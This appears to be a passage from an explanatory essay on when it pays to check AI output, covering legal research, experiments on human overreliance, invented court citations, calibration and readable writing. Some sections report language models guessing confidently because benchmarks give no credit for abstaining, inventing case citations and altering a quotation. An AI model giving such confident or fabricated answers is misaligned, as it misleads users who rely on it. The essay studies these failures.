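The practitioner has the stronger argument, at least for finding cases. Suppose a lawyer takes six hours to find the relevant cases and four to read them. If a model finds them in 12 minutes, the lawyer still has to spend four hours reading, but would have done that anyway. By the rule for asking once and checking, the model saves time if it produces a usable set of cases more than 42% of the time. Invented cases shouldn't take long to rule out either, since even automatic systems detect them well.

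The British lawyer had a stronger point about what a model leaves out. Like the lawyer, Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as a misquoted ruling, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case the model never mentioned. A draft doesn't show what is missing, and Williams says the only way to find out is to redo the work. Premise 4 is therefore close to literally true for omissions.

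Still, lawyers trust a junior colleague whose earlier work has held up, without redoing all of the research to check for missed cases. Similarly, under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, a lawyer may verify an AI tool's work less if prior testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

Williams replies to the paradox that this would work if anyone had measured what a lawyer needs to know, which is how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Researchers have published some failure rates, including 58% to 82% for general-purpose models on questions about case law and 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools. But each figure describes a few products at one moment, and none covers severity or the chance of catching an error. Without better evidence, a lawyer has to check everything or accept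 a risk of unknown size.

For more than a decade, courts have accepted a measured failure rate from software that sorts documents in large lawsuits into relevant and irrelevant ones. The software can sort millions of documents, and lawyers review a random sample to estimate what share of the relevant ones it found, as you could with the million PDFs.

Williams doubts that this will transfer easily to drafting. A brief is a single document, not a sample from a fixed collection, and one invented case in it can lead to sanctions. Researchers could still measure how often a tool misses the controlling case across several hundred briefs. The rate wouldn't show which briefs lack that case, but it would help a lawyer decide how much time to spend looking for missing cases.

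The figures would also go out of date. Companies keep changing their models, and even an unchanged tool can start giving wrong answers when courts overrule old cases.

People without a lawyer face the same uncertainty with fewer alternatives. Low-income Americans get no help or too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems, so many of them are choosing between a model's unchecked answer and no answer. Even a fairly unreliable answer may help a tenant decide whether to write to a landlord about a deposit, because a mistaken letter would do little harm. A tenant who gets a wrong answer about how many days are left to contest an eviction could lose their home, but they can check that answer, because the deadline is often printed on the court papers and the court clerk can usually confirm it.

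## Whether people check, and what makes checking cheaper

A tenant may be able to confirm an eviction deadline with one phone call, but that helps only if the tenant makes the call. Experiments show that people check more often when checking is easier and when mistakes do more harm, as the rule for when a check is worth the effort implies they should. But people also skip some checks that would take seconds.

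### Mazes of three sizes

Before chatbots became common, researchers had repeatedly found that people accepted an AI's answer when it was wrong, which is called overreliance. Explaining the answer didn't seem to help. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) suspected that the explanations had taken too much effort to use. In one earlier experiment, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage it was about. Premise 4 was roughly true of such tasks, so people had little reason to check.

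They made three predictions about overreliance:

- Explanations reduce it more on harder tasks.
- It falls as explanations become easier to follow.
- It falls as the reward for a right answer rises.

One study asked 731 people to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot study. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong, so they could check the exit by tracing the route instead of solving the maze themselves.

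| Study | People | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether the AI highlighted its route | Highlighting reduced overreliance in 50×50 mazes, but not in 10×10 or 25×25 mazes |
| 2 | 340, half of them from Study 1 | Highlighted route, or the same route in words ("left, up, right") | Less overreliance with highlighting |
| 3 | 286, mostly from Studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the mistake was | No overreliance when the route changed color at the wall |
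| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size and type of route | People gave up more pay for a highlighted route in larger mazes, and more for a highlighted route than a written one |

The results support all three predictions, except that Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected highlighting to help in the 25×25 mazes too and found no clear difference.

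The written routes contained the same information as the highlighted ones, yet they seemed to be no better than no explanation. Following directions like "left, left, up" through a large maze is tedious, and people apparently didn't do it.

The bonuses show that skipping a check can be reasonable. If the AI is wrong on one maze in five, a perfect check earns you an average of 0.2 cents per maze with the small bonus and 10 cents with the large one. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, 0.2 cents is worth less than a second of your time and 10 cents is worth half a minute.

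In Study 3, nobody accepted a wrong exit when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw that version. A real product would also probably not work this way, because software that can detect the wall could reject the answer.

The more important limitation is that the AI's mistakes were always visible, such as a line through a wall. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain nothing that obvious. The mazes were also a low-stakes game, which some participants enjoyed.

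### Accepting wrong answers

More recent experiments used questions that people could check without any explanation. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles of this type. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short justification. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, the share of right answers was:

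- 45.8% for people with no chatbot
- 71.0% when the chatbot was right
- 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong

People opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the AI's answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway. People without a chatbot got more than half of their answers wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it includes puzzles for which people never opened the chat. If all of the harm came from puzzles for which people opened the chat, the chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points.

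Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People with access rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it.

Lack of time doesn't seem to explain this. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate, but they followed wrong answers about as often as people with no limit.

Rewards combined with feedback helped more. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot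 was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle without it.

Shaw and Nave combined the payment with the feedback, so we can't tell from their experiment which mattered more. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback separately. Participants answered 30 two-choice reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

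When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People who had talked to the always-wrong model trusted it at least as much as others trusted the always-right one.

Jones and colleagues told these participants not to look anything up, and chose questions that students got right only 47% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence about answers the asker can't check. When people can't check the answers, using a model repeatedly doesn't teach them how reliable it is unless something else reveals its mistakes.

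### Invented court cases

Lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings have skipped an important check. A real case has a volume and page number, and looking up the citation in a legal database takes about a minute.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court opinions invented by ChatGPT. One was "*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*", complete with a volume, a page number and quotations. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the lawyers then submitted sworn statements that the cases were real, and the judge sanctioned them for acting in bad faith. They could have avoided this by looking up the six cases. In a later case, *Coomer v. Lindell*, a judge identified nearly thirty defective citations in one brief, including invented cases and misquotations.

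The 2,000 or more entries in the database of such incidents show that lawyers sometimes skip the check even when it takes little effort and they could lose a lot by skipping it. We can't use the entries to estimate how often this happens, because courts receive millions of filings a year and nobody counts the invented cases that lawyers find and delete.

People sometimes skip even quick checks because they underestimate how often the model is wrong. Many of the lawyers in the early cases said they hadn't known that a chatbot could invent a case, or had thought it worked like the legal database Westlaw. If you believe a tool never invents cases, even a one-minute check seems pointless. Not knowing has been a much weaker excuse since 2024, when the American Bar Association and several state bars told lawyers to learn the limitations of these tools before using them.

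Habit probably also matters. Before chatbots, a detailed citation was good evidence that a case existed, because making one up required deliberate fraud. So a lawyer reading a colleague's draft could focus on whether the cases supported the argument. Even after people start checking, a run of correct answers can weaken the habit. Restrepo and colleagues point out that a lawyer who finds the first few paragraphs accurate may relax before reaching the invented case.

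In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, Cao (2026) argues that penalties have solved this problem. Lawyers now check AI-generated briefs, Cao says, because the consequences of not checking are worse than the work of checking. Cao gives no data on how many lawyers check. Penalties must have some effect, but a US appeals court was still dealing with an AI-generated brief in 2026.

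Academic reviewers have less incentive than lawyers to check citations. Cao cites a report on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. At least 50 of them contained invented citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Any one citation is easy to look up, but a reviewer gains little from checking a whole list, and could reasonably hope that another reviewer had done it.

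### Linking claims to exact passages

A model can make checking easier by linking each claim to the sentence that supports it, so you don't have to search a whole page. This could matter a lot, since people solving the mazes used the route when it was highlighted and easy to follow, but seemed to ignore the same information when it was written out.

But people rarely follow links. They opened a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits. Many were probably asking about things that didn't need checking, but the figure is so low that some must have skipped checks that mattered.

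A product could instead show the supporting sentence beside the claim, so readers wouldn't have to click. The software should copy that sentence directly from the page, because a model that writes it out may change the wording, as Gemini did when it added words to a quotation from Radio France.

A sentence read alone can mislead when the next one qualifies it. Readers also can't tell from links what an answer leaves out, and the problem with Claude's summary of the Proto-Semitic homeland was an omission.

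### Stating confidence or declining to answer

A model can also save you effort by showing which answers most need checking. Suppose half of its answers are 99% likely to be right and the other half 81%. A check takes 10 minutes, and catching a mistake saves you 80. If you can't tell the two halves apart, a check saves an average of 8 minutes, which is less than it takes. If the model accurately labels which answers are less certain, you can check only those, and each check saves an average of about 15 minutes.

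This requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that about 81% of the answers it labels "81% likely" are right. Models often guess confidently instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They trace such errors to both stages of training. In the first stage, text prediction, a model can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. They prove a lower bound on errors for this kind of fact. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model fresh from this stage to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

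The proof relates writing answers to recognizing them. Imagine mixing true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones, and using the model to sort them by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Then, approximately,

$$\text{error rate when writing}\;\ge\;2\times\text{error rate when sorting}.$$

If the model can do no better than chance at telling correct birthdays from incorrect ones, it gets half of them wrong, so nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong. The result applies to questions with many possible wrong answers, and to models whose probabilities match the training text reasonably well.

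A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but the second stage of training often discourages this. Developers try to improve their models' scores on benchmarks, and most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

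They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $c$ then expects to score

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $c>t$. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it does better to decline.

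The best threshold depends on what you need the answer for. If a right answer gains you $B$ and a wrong one loses you $L$, you want an answer only when $c$ is greater than $L/(B+L)$. The threshold is 50% when $B$ and $L$ are equal, as in background reading, and about 91% when $L$ is ten times $B$.

You could put a threshold like this in your own prompt, but a model may ignore it, as the DeepSeek example shows. Kalai and colleagues argue for changing the benchmarks, but don't report results from a model trained under the new rules. Models might be able to follow them, since GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and became less so in the second.

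The drawback is that a cautious model leaves more questions unanswered, including some it would have got right. But a model's guesses may also affect the person who asks. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were less willing to admit they didn't know after receiving AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned them a reward.

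### Writing that readers can follow

If you have to read a paragraph twice, both asking and checking take longer. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared writing by nine recent models with human writing, looking for features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. All nine used more unusual word combinations than people did. They also more often paired verbs that suit living things with subjects that aren't alive, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." In conversation, most piled up more nouns and left out more optional words such as "that".

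The models could have put the same ideas more simply. When Clark and colleagues used software to translate the models' sentences into Japanese and back, which mostly keeps the meaning but changes the wording, many of these features became less common.

They suspect the cause is training that rewards correct solutions to math and coding problems but also favors short outputs. To test this, they trained a small model to turn data into sentences, with a penalty for length. It almost always chose the shorter of two phrasings, and began leaving out "that" in some constructions it hadn't been trained on. This shows that a length penalty can have such an effect, but not that it explains how the large models write.

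Developers can apparently make models write more plainly. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Claude Opus 5 on 19 of 21 comparisons, although the difference was clear in only eight. Clark and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the text, so we don't know how much time plainer writing would save.

Plain writing probably helps readers who can check an answer find mistakes faster, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing to readers who can't.

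### Supplying something testable

A model can sometimes give you something you can test instead of only an answer. If you need the total of a year's expenses, you could ask for a spreadsheet formula and try it on three rows you have added up yourself.

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy on the 120 puzzles in the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to recolor every plus-shaped yellow cluster light blue.

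The researchers gave the puzzles to gemini-3.5-flash, a Google model, in two ways. When it produced the new grids directly, with 12 tries for each, it solved 93 puzzles. When it had to write a program that a computer could test on the examples, the best program-writing method solved 68. Direct answers used slightly more calls to the model, nearly 17 per puzzle compared with at most 16 for programs. But the extra calls don't seem to be the main reason for the gap, because direct answers with one try per grid did about as well as programs with five to ten calls per puzzle.

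Passing the test was also weak evidence that a program was right. The model found a program that fitted every example for 106 puzzles, but at most 68 of those puzzles (64%) were solved that way. The direct answers, which nobody could test, solved 77.5% of all the puzzles. A wrong program can pass because many different rules can fit three examples, as with the faulty leap-year function.

Failing the test was much more informative, since programs that failed an example almost never produced the right grid. Having programs to test also let the computer stop once it had two that fitted every example but gave different answers for the new grid, which saved up to 49% of the permitted calls. It could also recombine programs the model had already written, which solved about nine more puzzles without further calls.

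The accuracy lost by asking for a program instead of a direct answer may not shrink as models improve. With a newer model, gemini-3.8-flash, direct answers' lead grew to more than 30 puzzles. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues didn't try asking for the answer first and then for a program that explains it, which might keep more of the accuracy.

The value of a testable answer depends on the test. A proof that Lean accepts is almost certainly valid. Checking an answer against three example grids, or three rows of a spreadsheet, will catch many mistakes but miss others.

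### When an explanation only adds trust

All of these measures could backfire by making answers more persuasive without making them more accurate. Before the maze experiments, several studies had found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answers, whether or not the answers were right. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that language models persuaded people much more in conversation than by just stating an answer. Citations can have the same effect. The made-up quotations and page numbers in *Mata* made the invented cases look more credible.

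An explanation helps if it looks different when the answer is wrong and someone checks it. The highlighted routes met the first condition because the wrong ones crossed a wall. An invented citation also differs from a real one, but readers will notice only if they try to find the case.

Software can do some of this checking. If an automatic citation checker runs on every draft before the lawyer reads it, finding invented cases no longer depends on the lawyer's habits or suspicions, though the lawyer still has to read the real cases.

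Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by making them wait for the AI's explanation. In an earlier study that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, measures like this reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the AI's correct answers. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a company that designs its product around users' preferences may make them less careful.
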